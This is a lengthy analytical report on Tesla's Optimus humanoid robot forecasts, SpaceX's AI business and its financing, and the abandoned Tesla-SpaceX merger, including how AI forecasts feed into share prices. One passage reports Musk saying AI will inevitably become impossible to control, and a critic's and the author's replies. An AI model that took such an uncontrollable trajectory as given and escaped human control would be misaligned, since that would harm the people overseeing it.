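Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of the current one, into Optimus in the spring of 2027, and this should improve the robot's AI. The software may well be ready before the hands are, because AI has been improving very fast and Tesla can update the software on every robot overnight but can't replace their gears that quickly.

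### What Musk promised, and when

At Tesla's staff meeting in March 2025, Musk's target was 5,000 Optimus robots that year, according to Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Tesla All-Hands summary*. By that October, mass production had slipped to 2026, according to a summary of the earnings call on the investors' website longportapp.cn. In January 2026, Axios reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Musk expected to sell humanoid robots by the end of 2027.

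| Date | What Musk or Tesla said | Position in early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Announced the robot, with a dancer in a costume; a prototype would probably follow in 2022 | Kept: a prototype walked on stage in September 2022 | Kahn |
| September 2022 | "Millions of units" at less than $20,000 each | None on sale | Kahn |
| 2024 | A price of $20,000 to $30,000 | No official price; some analysts expect $50,000 to $100,000 | Schurman |
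| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Almost certainly missed; mass production slipped to 2026 | Quartr, longportapp.cn |
| October 2025 | Third version to appear in the first quarter of 2026 | Late, partly because of the hands, according to people in the industry | longportapp.cn, Yicai |
| October 2025 | Production line to start before the end of 2026 | Kept | longportapp.cn, 李 |
| January 2026 | Sales by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Axios |
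| October 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Due at the end of the month | Schurman |
| October 2026 | Full rate at least a year away; deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Lambert |
| 3 December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

Musk was much better at keeping promises to show a prototype or start production than promises to build a certain number of robots. The prototype arrived in the year he had given and the production line started on time, but Tesla apparently didn't build the 5,000 robots he had promised. This makes sense because a prototype needs only one working example of each part, whatever it costs, while volume production needs all 10,000 parts to work in every robot.

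He has also become more careful about quantities. On the first-quarter 2026 earnings call, he told investors it was "literally impossible to predict" how quickly production would grow, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Growth Warning* (2026). In October he said reaching the full rate would take at least a year, but gave no maximum.

The target from the December meeting will be hard to judge because neither "useful" nor "at scale" is defined by a number. Tesla could claim to have met it at 2,000 robots a week or at 20,000. Accounts of the meeting also differ on when homes will get Optimus. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports Musk saying that it could reach consumers in roughly a year, about when the first industrial customers receive theirs. 凤凰网 reports that industrial customers would come first, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, with homes following as output grows. The second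 order is more believable because a factory can fence off a robot that might fall over, which a family with a toddler can't do.

凤凰网 reports that the cost of making an Optimus was approaching the cost Tesla expects for its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi priced at $29,990. The cost is presumably somewhat below $29,990, which would fit Musk's 2024 estimate but not his 2022 one.

Missed dates are weak evidence that Optimus will fail, since Tesla sells cars in large numbers even though many of its models came late. They are much better evidence about timing. Anyone using Musk's dates to plan a purchase or value a company should probably add a year or more to those that involve large numbers of robots.

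### Rivals

Musk said in October that nobody was close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, and Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker owned by Hyundai, look at least as far along. Lambert adds that every company in the field is struggling with hands, durability and AI, so Tesla's difficulties don't indicate unusual incompetence.

Boston Dynamics showed the production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026 and said it had already committed that year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. XPeng was aiming to begin mass-producing its robot, Iron, by the end of 2026. Like Optimus, both robots have a carmaker's factories available as a first place to work.

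The Californian start-up Figure has published operating results, which are more useful than a target. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had spent about 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in around 1,250 hours. That is real work, at about one part every 50 seconds, but it was a single task and 1,250 hours is less than two months of round-the-clock operation. Figure said the forearm failed most often, and Tesla's engineers are worried about the same part.

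Unitree, a Chinese company, is ahead of Tesla in volume. It said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the year Musk had hoped Tesla would make 5,000 Optimus robots. Many of them went to laboratories and universities, which buy robots to experiment on. The figure therefore shows that Unitree can manufacture and sell cheap humanoids, but not that they can replace a worker.

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because shipments, commitments and shifts at BMW measure different things. But Tesla's second-quarter update includes no Optimus sales and no measured results from factory work, so Musk's claim to a large lead depends mostly on the size of the production line and on confidence in Tesla's AI. Musk may also have helped create the competition. Kahn predicted in 2022 that Musk's interest would draw serious money into humanoid robots whatever became of Optimus.

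### What Optimus could do on 29 September

When Musk spoke at the White House, nobody outside Tesla could order an Optimus. Eight days later, Schurman found no way for homes or businesses to reserve one, and no official price or release date. The Fremont line was just starting up, and its first robots were going to the Academy for training.

Optimus could walk, carry boxes and water plants, and Tesla had shown all three on stage or in videos by 2022. Robots were reportedly already working in Tesla's factories. Schurman's report doesn't identify their jobs, but Musk had told investors earlier in the year that they would begin with simple ones. In the robot's best-known recent public appearance, about a year before, one knocked over some water bottles and fell on its back.

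Musk was predicting what future robots will do and didn't say that Optimus could do any of it yet, so none of this refutes his forecast. But his example that afternoon was medical care better than the best that money can buy, and robots are much further from providing that than from moving boxes. In July 2026, Yicai reported on a study in which a humanoid robot took part in two operations on pigs. A human surgeon was in charge, and the robot did not perform either operation by itself.

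## xAI, its owner SpaceX, and the proposed merger with Tesla

xAI is the business with which Musk is trying to build superintelligence, the other half of his White House forecast. It belongs to SpaceX, whose AI operations took in more revenue than its Starlink satellites in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that money probably came from renting computers to rival AI developers, not from xAI's own Grok models. That autumn, SpaceX also negotiated a merger with Tesla that would have put the robots and the AI in one company under Musk's control. The two companies gave up on 7 December because they could not agree on a price.

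### How SpaceX came to own xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It took over his social network X on 28 March 2025, and his company SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June. It planned to raise about $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each.

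Musk controlled both sides of the first two deals. Accountants treat such deals as reorganizations, so SpaceX restated its past results as if X and xAI had always been part of it. The prices are also weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. A deal with Tesla would be harder because Musk has only about a fifth of the votes there.

SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.4% of its votes after the listing, according to its prospectus. His supervoting shares also let him choose a majority of the directors without other shareholders' support.

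### What the AI business earns

SpaceX reports xAI, X, its data centres and the coding tool Cursor as a single segment. By the time it published its third-quarter results on 20 October, it had renamed this segment "Super Intelligence" (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Fortune). Musk had used the same term at the White House three weeks earlier.

| SpaceX's AI segment ($ billion) | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
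|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.26 | probably above +0.4 |
| Capital investment | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

The 2025 revenue and investment figures come from the investor Tunguz's (2026) breakdown of the prospectus, and the losses for 2025 and the first quarter come from Morningstar. Revenue was flat until the spring of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that first-quarter revenue was about a third less than Twitter (now X) alone once made in a quarter. Musk's AI business still got most of its revenue from the shrunken social network, while its laboratory was very expensive to run.

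In May, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing in SpaceX's data centres, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* (2026). The contract runs through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to prospectus excerpts that readers posted in a forum thread started by cachecow, *SpaceX S-1* (2026). One unnamed customer supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) concluded that the figure points to Anthropic.

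If Anthropic paid the full fee throughout the third quarter, it paid $3.75 billion, about half of the AI segment's revenue. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $538 million, or 7%. That would leave roughly $3.3 billion for everything else, including rent from Google, sales of Cursor and payments from Grok users. SpaceX named greater use of Grok as one reason for the growth, but Grok would have brought in at most 43% of the segment's revenue, and probably much less.

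The AI segment's operating profit for the third quarter has to be estimated by subtraction. SpaceX as a whole made $2.79 billion and its Starlink segment made $2.37 billion, so the AI and rocket segments together made about $0.42 billion. If the rocket segment lost money, as it did in the first half of the year, the AI segment made more than $0.42 billion. The AI segment had lost $1.26 billion in the previous quarter.

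SpaceX's AI segment invested about $40 billion over the first nine months of 2026, far more than its $11 billion of revenue. Its data centres had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in the middle of the year, up from 0.4 a year before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The 1.4 gigawatts is about as much electricity as a million American homes use. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts the whole company would invest another $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter. That would bring the company's total for the year to $83 billion to $88 billion, more than it set out to raise from its listing.

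The rental income is also less secure than a three-year contract suggests. Full payments until May 2029 would total about $44 billion, but SiliconANGLE puts the contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion. SpaceX evidently doesn't count the full three years of payments as firm. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry. Anthropic can pay its rent only as long as it keeps getting money from its own customers and investors.

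Musk's financial interest in superintelligence extends beyond Grok. By renting out computers, he earns money even if Anthropic or Google builds it, provided that AI developers keep believing they need more computers. If they stop, he loses money, because SpaceX would own tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that go out of date quickly.

### Where Grok stood

By autumn 2026, Grok was behind the strongest publicly available models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of those three companies were renting computers from SpaceX. A developer that expected its model to overtake the others soon would have good reason to keep its chips for itself, although Musk may simply have built more capacity than xAI could use.

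SpaceX also entered the market for coding tools by buying Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion. That is more than five times the AI segment's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

At his first meeting with Cursor's staff, in August, Musk reportedly told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replied that if nobody can control the result, it doesn't matter who gets there first. This overlooks the possibility that the builder might shape an AI's goals before losing control of it, much as parents influence children who later make their own decisions. But Musk apparently didn't make that argument, and his remark is hard to reconcile with his statement at the White House about five weeks later that abundance was "by far the most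 likely outcome".

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. Musk typically uses the term for AI smarter than the smartest human, according to Molla (2026), in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, which is closer to superintelligence. Molla collected several of his forecasts:

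- In April 2024, he predicted AGI within two years. April 2026 passed without it.
- In October 2025, he gave xAI's Grok 5 a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI. No single outcome could show that estimate to be wrong, and it implied a 90% chance that Grok 5 would not be first.
- In December 2025, he said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026. It had not done so by the first week of December 2026.
- In about March 2026, he said Tesla would be one of the companies to reach AGI, and probably the first to put it in a humanoid body. He set no date.

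AI improved enormously over those two and a half years, so Musk was much closer to the truth than people who expected progress to stall. But as with Optimus, he has predicted the direction of progress better than its timing, and he was wrong about how soon AI would reach his own standard.

The March forecast was also the most explicit in presenting AGI as a Tesla achievement. Molla notes that Musk had mostly tied AGI to xAI until then. Tesla's shareholders had little reason to pay for AGI that belonged to another company, but they might pay for AGI built into Tesla's own Optimus robot.

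The Next Web reports that Musk has also predicted SpaceX will reach $1 trillion in revenue by 2030. At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX takes in $58 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow about seventeenfold.

### Dealings between Tesla and xAI

Tesla invested roughly $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the merger talks (Parekh, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI weeks later, and Tesla apparently ended up with SpaceX shares instead. In the second quarter, Tesla recorded a $1 billion gain on a SpaceX holding it had acquired in March, two and a half times its operating profit of $398 million that quarter. The gain was on paper and depended on the price investors put on SpaceX at the end of June.

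Optimism about AI can therefore raise Tesla's reported profit without Tesla selling anything, and disappointment can lower it. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August, SpaceX's share price had fallen about 50% from its peak of $211, reached days after the listing.

SpaceX is also a Tesla customer, and in the second quarter of 2026 it bought $295 million of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, for its data centres. Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 2026* (2026) puts SpaceX's total purchases since 2025 at over $800 million and calls the company one of the largest known customers of Tesla's energy business. But the second-quarter purchases were only about 1% of Tesla's revenue.

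Technology moves in both directions between Tesla and SpaceX. Tesla has offered Grok as a voice assistant in its cars since July 2025, which gives xAI a large group of potential users. Tesla also said on its second-quarter call that it was working with SpaceX on AI chips and on Digital Optimus, a project to build AI agents that do office work on a computer, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

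Tesla and SpaceX's most expensive joint project is likely to be Terafab, a chip factory planned for Austin, Texas. Tesla reported in its second-quarter update that it was choosing sites and buying equipment for semiconductor manufacturing. Both companies need huge numbers of chips, Tesla for cars and robots and SpaceX for data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a shared factory would give the two a supply that their competitors couldn't buy up first.

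Musk is on both sides of all these dealings, as he owns about 40% of SpaceX and about 20% of Tesla. If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by a dollar, he would lose 20 cents through Tesla and gain 40 cents through SpaceX. That gives him a reason to favour SpaceX, but it doesn't show that he has. Tesla's $2 billion investment had apparently grown by half by the end of June.

### The lawsuit over xAI

Three Tesla shareholders, including the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware in June 2024, arguing that xAI should have belonged to Tesla from the start. They sued on Tesla's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Their claim relies on an old rule that directors may not take for themselves a business opportunity that fairly belongs to their company. They argued that Musk had told investors Tesla was an AI company, then founded a separate one and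 supplied it with Tesla's engineers and with Nvidia chips that Tesla had reserved. In August 2024, the plaintiffs asked the court to combine the case with two related ones.

Musk said publicly that Tesla had nowhere to plug in the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. That explains the timing of one shipment but not why Tesla didn't own the laboratory. A better defence is that competing in AI is expensive. The AI segment invested about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Tesla had planned to invest over $25 billion in everything from batteries to robots for the whole year, and later cut that forecast to over $20 billion. Tesla's directors might reasonably have turned the opportunity down. But the rule would normally require Musk to let them decide, and Tesla later paid $2 billion for a small stake in xAI.

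A merger might have ended the case. Delaware law generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to remain its shareholders, and after a merger the plaintiffs would have held shares in SpaceX instead.

### How the merger talks began

Investors expected a merger long before Musk announced one. Six days after SpaceX's listing, legal experts said that shareholders who objected could do little about it, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). When an analyst asked Musk about the idea on Tesla's earnings call in July, he answered, "There's more and more overlap, especially with Terafab," S&P Global reported.

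On 20 October, during SpaceX's earnings call, Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX had both formed special committees at the request of shareholders. He saw "a lot of merit to combining the companies", according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). A special committee is a small group of directors who are supposed to be independent of the person with the conflict of interest, in this case Musk, who would otherwise have been negotiating for both companies.

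Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung represented Tesla. Roelof Botha and Randy Glein represented SpaceX. Parekh, citing a Financial Times report, writes that bankers were preparing models for an all-stock deal, in which SpaceX would pay only with its own shares. One person close to the talks said there was more friction than outsiders assumed. The committees hoped to agree by the end of the year, and Parekh expected shareholder votes and regulatory approvals to run into 2027.

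Musk was not supposed to take part in the committees' discussions, but the Financial Times expected him to decide afterwards who would run the finances and which directors would stay. Directors who know that the chief executive will soon choose among them have limited independence, though the committees did refuse a deal in the end.

### Why relative prices matter

The central question in an all-stock merger is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that a Tesla shareholder gets for each Tesla share. If the committees simply used market prices, the ratio would be 2.39 based on trading the morning after Musk's announcement, when Tesla was at $387.72 and SpaceX at $162.41. At the previous day's closing prices, it would be 2.53.

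Tesla's share price rose 3.8% that morning, and SpaceX's rose 9.9%. Because the number of SpaceX shares Tesla's shareholders would receive in a merger depends on the two companies' relative prices, they would have received almost 6% fewer at the new prices than at the old ones.

In late November, Tesla was worth about $1.55 trillion and SpaceX about $1.75 trillion, or $3.3 trillion together. The table shows what happens if enthusiasm lifts one or both prices by 10% just before the companies sign a merger agreement, and the combined company later turns out to be worth $3.3 trillion. It assumes Musk owns 20% of Tesla and 40% of SpaceX.

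| Prices at signing | Tesla holders' share of the combined company | What Tesla holders end up with | What SpaceX holders end up with | Effect on Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November prices | 47.0% | $1,550 billion | $1,750 billion | none |
| Tesla up 10% | 49.3% | $1,629 billion | $1,671 billion | loses $16 billion |
| SpaceX up 10% | 44.6% | $1,472 billion | $1,828 billion | gains $16 billion |
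| Both up 10% | 47.0% | $1,550 billion | $1,750 billion | none |

If Tesla's share price rises and SpaceX's stays the same, about $79 billion in value moves from SpaceX's owners to Tesla's, even though neither business has changed. The exchange ratio is normally fixed once the companies sign, so later price changes don't affect how much of the merged company each group owns.

These figures weaken the suspicion that Musk praised robots to get a better merger price for Tesla. He owns a larger share of SpaceX, so he would have gained more if investors had become more enthusiastic about AI than about robots. He predicted abundance from both, and if that had raised the two companies' prices by the same percentage, the exchange ratio would not have changed.

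The takeover clause in Musk's Tesla pay award gave him a reason to want a higher price for Tesla. He would earn shares from the award in a takeover only if Tesla was worth at least $2 trillion, and it closed at $1.62 trillion on the last trading day before the talks ended. A premium of about 24% would have reached the target and earned him the first tranche, worth about $8 billion. But that premium would have cost him more than four times as much through his SpaceX shares, after subtracting the gain on his Tesla shares.

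### Votes before and after

A merger would have changed Musk's power over Tesla much more than his wealth. Parekh estimates that Musk would have had about 74% of the votes in the combined company if SpaceX had kept its supervoting shares. He had 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla.

The share and vote counts support that estimate. The prospectus implies that SpaceX has around 13 billion shares carrying about 59 billion votes. To buy Tesla at November prices, SpaceX would have needed to issue another 11.5 billion ordinary shares with one vote each. Musk would then have held about 52 billion of 70.5 billion votes, or 74%, while owning about 31% of the combined company.

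Tesla's other shareholders would have lost most of their voting power. They have about 80% of Tesla's votes, enough to outvote Musk if they agree. In the combined company, they would have owned well over a third of the shares but had only about 13% of the votes, roughly half the 25% that Musk had spent years seeking for himself at Tesla.

Dow (2026) warned in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the deal would dilute every shareholder except Musk, including people who own the shares through index funds. But as with the pay award, a smaller percentage of a larger company can be worth just as much, and Musk's own percentage of SpaceX would have fallen too. Dow is right about control, because the merger would have transferred most of it from Tesla's shareholders to Musk.

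Tesla's shareholders could have refused the merger. It needed approval from the holders of half of all Tesla shares, not just half of those voted, according to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026). Not voting would in effect have been a vote against it. If Musk's shares counted, his 20% would have supplied about 40% of the total needed, or about 35% if Tesla also counted the unearned shares in his pay award. Other investors would have had to provide the rest. At SpaceX, Musk could have won a vote alone. The legal experts' view from June therefore fits SpaceX's shareholders much better than Tesla's.

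### The case for merging

Musk argued that a merger would let the companies cooperate more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). He has a point about robots, because Optimus needs an AI that understands instructions and plans a job, and xAI develops models that could help with this. xAI, in turn, lacks the data about the physical world that thousands of Tesla robots will collect. Both companies design chips and want to make them at Terafab.

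A merger would also remove the reason for Tesla and SpaceX to argue over which of them gets an engineer, a chip or an invention. At present, every contract between them has to be fair to both companies' shareholders, who can sue if they think it isn't. The lawsuit over xAI is about this problem, which a merger would prevent in the future.

### The case against

The companies were already doing most of these things together without merging, including planning Terafab, working on Digital Optimus and trading batteries. Supporters of a merger therefore had to show what it could achieve that a contract couldn't. Avoiding conflicts of interest is an advantage of merging, but Musk created those conflicts by founding xAI outside Tesla.

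New Constructs, an investment research firm, called a SpaceX deal "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders" (Tiarsmith, 2026). In this view, Tesla's share price is far above what its business can justify, and SpaceX would have been exchanging good shares for overpriced ones. But SpaceX's own price also depends heavily on expectations, so its shares might have been overpriced too.

The merger would have exposed Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's spending as well. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's annual capital investment will reach $197 billion in 2028 and its debt $350 billion in 2029. An investor who wants to invest in humanoid robots might not want to pay for data centres on that scale or a city on Mars.

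Tiarsmith adds "a possible China sale" to the obstacles, presumably because Tesla makes cars in Shanghai and SpaceX works for the American military.

### How the talks ended

In early December, many investors were treating the merger as nearly certain, but Tiarsmith quotes Denholm, Tesla's chair and one of its negotiators, as saying, "We have not yet reached agreement, and we cannot guarantee that we will."

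On 7 December, both companies told the US securities regulator that the talks were over. Tesla said the committees had failed to agree on terms, including valuation, and SpaceX cited disagreement over "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Neither published the ratios it had offered.

Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, called the merger "basically a math problem" in an interview quoted in Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*. Tesla's shares had already risen by about 15%, and a buyer would usually be expected to pay a premium of 20% to 30%, which would have made Tesla 38% to 50% more expensive than before the rise. On the final Friday, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion. With a 25% premium, Tesla's shareholders would have received 53% of the combined company and gained about $190 billion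 at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. This gave SpaceX's directors good reason to refuse, regardless of their views on robots.

Tesla's shares fell as much as 12.5% that Monday, wiping out about $200 billion in market value, while SpaceX's rose about 2% before the market opened. The fall suggests that investors had been counting on a generous offer. Some may have believed that the merger would improve both businesses, so the fall doesn't prove that Tesla was overpriced. Musk's fortune shrank by more than $25 billion, according to a Forbes estimate that Stumpf cites.

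The joint work on Terafab continues, and the merger may return. McNeill saw high odds that the companies would revisit it in six months.

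## How forecasts about robots and AI enter a share price

Tesla was worth about $1.39 trillion on the day Musk spoke at the White House. That was more than 300 times its operating profit over the last four reported quarters, which was $4.4 billion. At 25 times, a fairly generous price for an established company, Tesla would have been worth about $110 billion. Nearly everything above that came from what investors expected it to earn later from self-driving cars, batteries and robots. Optimus could therefore add to Tesla's market value even though nobody outside the company could buy one.

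### From a robot to a share price

Investors can value a future product by guessing the profit it will make, multiplying by the chance that it works, and reducing the result because the money arrives late:

value today = probability × (robots a year × price × profit margin × earnings multiple) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The earnings multiple is how many years' worth of profit people will pay for the business once it is running. The discount rate is the yearly return investors want for waiting and taking a risk. With inputs chosen only for illustration, the calculation goes like this:

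1. Tesla sells a million robots a year at $30,000 each, for revenue of $30 billion.
2. It keeps 20% of that as profit, or $6 billion.
3. Investors pay 25 times profit, so the robot business is worth $150 billion.
4. There is a 50% chance of all this, which brings the value down to $75 billion.
5. It takes five years, and investors want 12% a year. Dividing by 1.12 five times leaves about $43 billion.

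Tesla designed its Fremont line to build up to a million robots a year. With these inputs, that output accounts for about 3% of Tesla's market value, or $11 a share.

A forecast can change several of these terms. If it raises investors' estimate of the chance from 50% to 60%, the value rises by a fifth. If it persuades them that the robots will arrive a year sooner, the value rises by 12%. Musk's confidence at the White House may affect their estimate of the probability, but his forecast had no date, so it gave them no new figure for the number of years.

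Interest rates also affect the share price, and Musk has no control over them. On 29 September the yield on 30-year US government bonds passed 5.6%, the highest since June 2002, according to 中国证券报's *美股下跌，芯片、光通信股逆势大涨* (2026). When investors can earn more from safe bonds, they usually want higher returns from risky shares. Raising the discount rate in the example from 12% to 13% reduces the value of robots five years away by 4% and robots twenty years away by 16%.

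The formula is crude because it leaves out the cost of building factories and assigns no value to failure, though a failed humanoid might still leave Tesla with useful motors or software. An analyst can also easily count the same risk twice, by lowering the probability of success because the robot may not work and then raising the discount rate for the same reason.

A bigger problem is that abundance wouldn't necessarily be good for Tesla's profits. Robots that make most goods cheap would presumably make robots cheap as well, and Tesla could keep charging $30,000 only if competitors couldn't match its robot. If the price in the example fell by half and the margin fell to 5%, selling a million robots a year would be worth $5 billion today instead of $43 billion. An investor could therefore believe everything Musk said at the White House and still think Tesla's shares were too expensive.

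### If Optimus were 80% of Tesla

On 1 September 2025, Musk wrote on X that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus. He had just published the company's fourth "master plan", the first to mention robots, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Will Derive 80% of Its Value From Optimus Robot, Musk Says* (2025). About three-quarters of Tesla's revenue came from cars at the time, according to Axios' *Musk*.

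Musk was talking about the future, and he didn't say that Optimus already made up 80% of the share price. But it is worth asking what investors would have to believe if it did. 证券时报's *清晨暴力拉升，马斯克利好突袭* (2026) put Tesla's market value above $1.46 trillion on 2 October, when the shares stood at $370.59. On 29 September they closed at about $353, which gives the $1.39 trillion. Four-fifths of that is $1.11 trillion. Keeping the price, margin, multiple and discount rate from the example, the formula can run backwards to find the sales that would justify it:

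| Chance of success | Years until the sales arrive | Robots needed a year | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 13 million | $390 billion |
| 50% | 5 | 26 million | $780 billion |
| 50% | 10 | 46 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 20% | 10 | 115 million | $3.5 trillion |

Tesla's total revenue in late 2026 was running at about $110 billion a year. Even an investor who was certain of success would need Optimus alone to bring in more than three times that by 2031. The second row calls for more than twice the planned capacity of Tesla's two robot factories combined. (The market value here counts the shares in Musk's unearned pay award. Leaving them out lowers every figure in the last two columns by about a tenth.)

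These numbers are very large but not impossible. More optimistic assumptions would reduce them, and a 40% margin, for instance, would halve the number of robots. Even so, few investors probably valued Optimus at 80% of Tesla in September 2026, unless they were much more confident than the company's production record justified.

### The $30 trillion

In July 2025, Musk told a gathering of Tesla owners that Optimus could one day bring in $30 trillion a year. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* (2025), he began with "Hypothetically, if Tesla was making one billion of these a year" and guessed at a price of around $30,000 each. The multiplication is correct, but the difficulty is the assumed volume of one billion robots a year.

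World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so spending on one company's robots would equal a quarter of it. That is about what the world now spends on all new buildings, machines and infrastructure. The comparison slightly overstates the robots' share, because revenue includes the cost of parts bought from suppliers and economic output doesn't count those twice, but today's economy plainly couldn't afford that much spending.

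A much larger economy might support $30 trillion in robot revenue. If each robot lasted five years, five billion would be at work, more than the number of human workers. If each produced $10,000 a year more than it cost to run, they would add $50 trillion to output, more than enough to cover that revenue. The revenue forecast therefore assumes that something like the age of abundance has already arrived, so it can't be used as evidence that abundance is coming.

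Musk's earlier figures were much smaller. Electrek reported that at Tesla's shareholder meeting in June 2024, he estimated the market for humanoids at about a billion robots a year and thought Tesla should get at least 10% of it, selling robots for $20,000 that cost $10,000 to make. A 10% share would bring in $2 trillion a year. *As EV sales continue to plummet* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that by early 2025 he was talking about more than $10 trillion. The July figure was fifteen times the 2024 one, mostly because he now assumed Tesla would make every robot in the market instead of one in ten. Musk called the July figure hypothetical, but headlines tend to omit that.

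He also turned the 2024 figures into a market value. A hundred million robots earning $10,000 profit each would make $1 trillion a year, which at 20 times profit is worth $20 trillion, according to Wearable Technologies' *Optimus Robots Could Make Tesla a $25 Trillion Company*. Self-driving taxis supplied the other $5 trillion in the title. This calculation uses the same formula but leaves out the probability and the discount for time. With a 50% chance of success, a fifteen-year wait and a 12% annual discount rate, the $20 trillion falls to $1.8 trillion, which is still more than Tesla's market value in September 2026. With a 20% chance and a twenty-year wait, it falls to about $400 billion. Reasonable people could hold either set of assumptions, and Tesla's sales so far can't show which is closer.

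Outside forecasts for humanoid robots are also large, though smaller than Musk's hypothetical, in which Tesla builds a billion robots a year. Rogelberg cites a May 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast of a $5 trillion market by 2050, with a billion robots in use.

### What analysts put in their models

Alexander Potter of the investment bank Piper Sandler was one of the most optimistic analysts in 2026. In May, he divided Tesla into 17 product lines, which didn't include Optimus. He estimated the cash each would generate over twenty years and discounted the total to a present value of $400 a share. Potter concluded that anyone buying at $400 got the robot for free, according to Yahoo Finance's *Tesla*.

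The shares cost $445 that day. Potter's price target, his estimate of what they should be worth, was $500, which included $100 for Optimus and every other business he had left out of the model, according to Stocktwits' *TSLA Stock Rises After Piper Sandler Declares Optimus Is Free*. That left $400 for the businesses he had modeled, so by his estimate buyers were still paying $45 a share for Optimus and the others. He thought Optimus might be worth more than the rest of Tesla combined but found it hard to value, so the $100 was more of a placeholder than a calculation.

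By 29 September the shares had fallen to about $353, 12% below the $400 at which Potter valued Tesla without Optimus. On his figures, buyers were paying nothing for the robot. The simpler explanation is that investors valued the 17 product lines behind the $400 at less than he did. Those lines include robotaxis and self-driving subscriptions, so the $400 also depended heavily on forecasts about AI.

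Barchart's *This Analyst Is Already Counting Optimus for 6% of Tesla's Price Target* describes a more cautious valuation, which assigns $29 a share to Optimus, $140 to robotaxis and $213 to self-driving software. Robotaxis and self-driving software together count for about twelve times as much as Optimus. Barchart considers the Optimus figure reasonable because the robot is probably years away from earning money.

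On the illustrative inputs above, $29 a share corresponds to Tesla selling about 2.7 million robots a year, and $100 a share to about 9 million. The two figures are 8% and 28% of the share price on 29 September, so even the bullish one is far below 80%. According to Webull's *Tesla's $20 Trillion Secret*, Tom Narayan of RBC Capital also included Optimus when he added up the value of Tesla's parts in an earlier note, which had a price target of $325.

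JPMorgan cut its Tesla price target from $445 to $415 on 28 September, the day before Musk's forecast, and kept a neutral rating, according to Rich (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Shares Down 3.9% After Analyst Downgrade*. The new target was still 16% above the market price. New Constructs, at the bearish end, considered Tesla heavily overpriced, which is hard to reconcile with a high value for Optimus.

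Tesla's admirers also disagree with each other. Days before Musk's 80% post, the fund manager Ark Invest said robotaxis could make up 90% of Tesla's value by 2029, Axios reported. The two forecasts could both be right only if Optimus later overtook robotaxis as a share of Tesla's value.

Some of these firms have money at stake in Musk's businesses. Ark's funds own Tesla shares, so Ark gains if others accept its valuation. Morgan Stanley led the banks that lent $13 billion for Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. JPMorgan, by contrast, sued Tesla in 2021 over a financial contract and dropped the case three years later. American rules require banks to disclose in their research reports when they do business with a company they rate. Such conflicts are a reason to check an analyst's inputs, which is easier when the analyst publishes them, as Potter did for everything except the robot.

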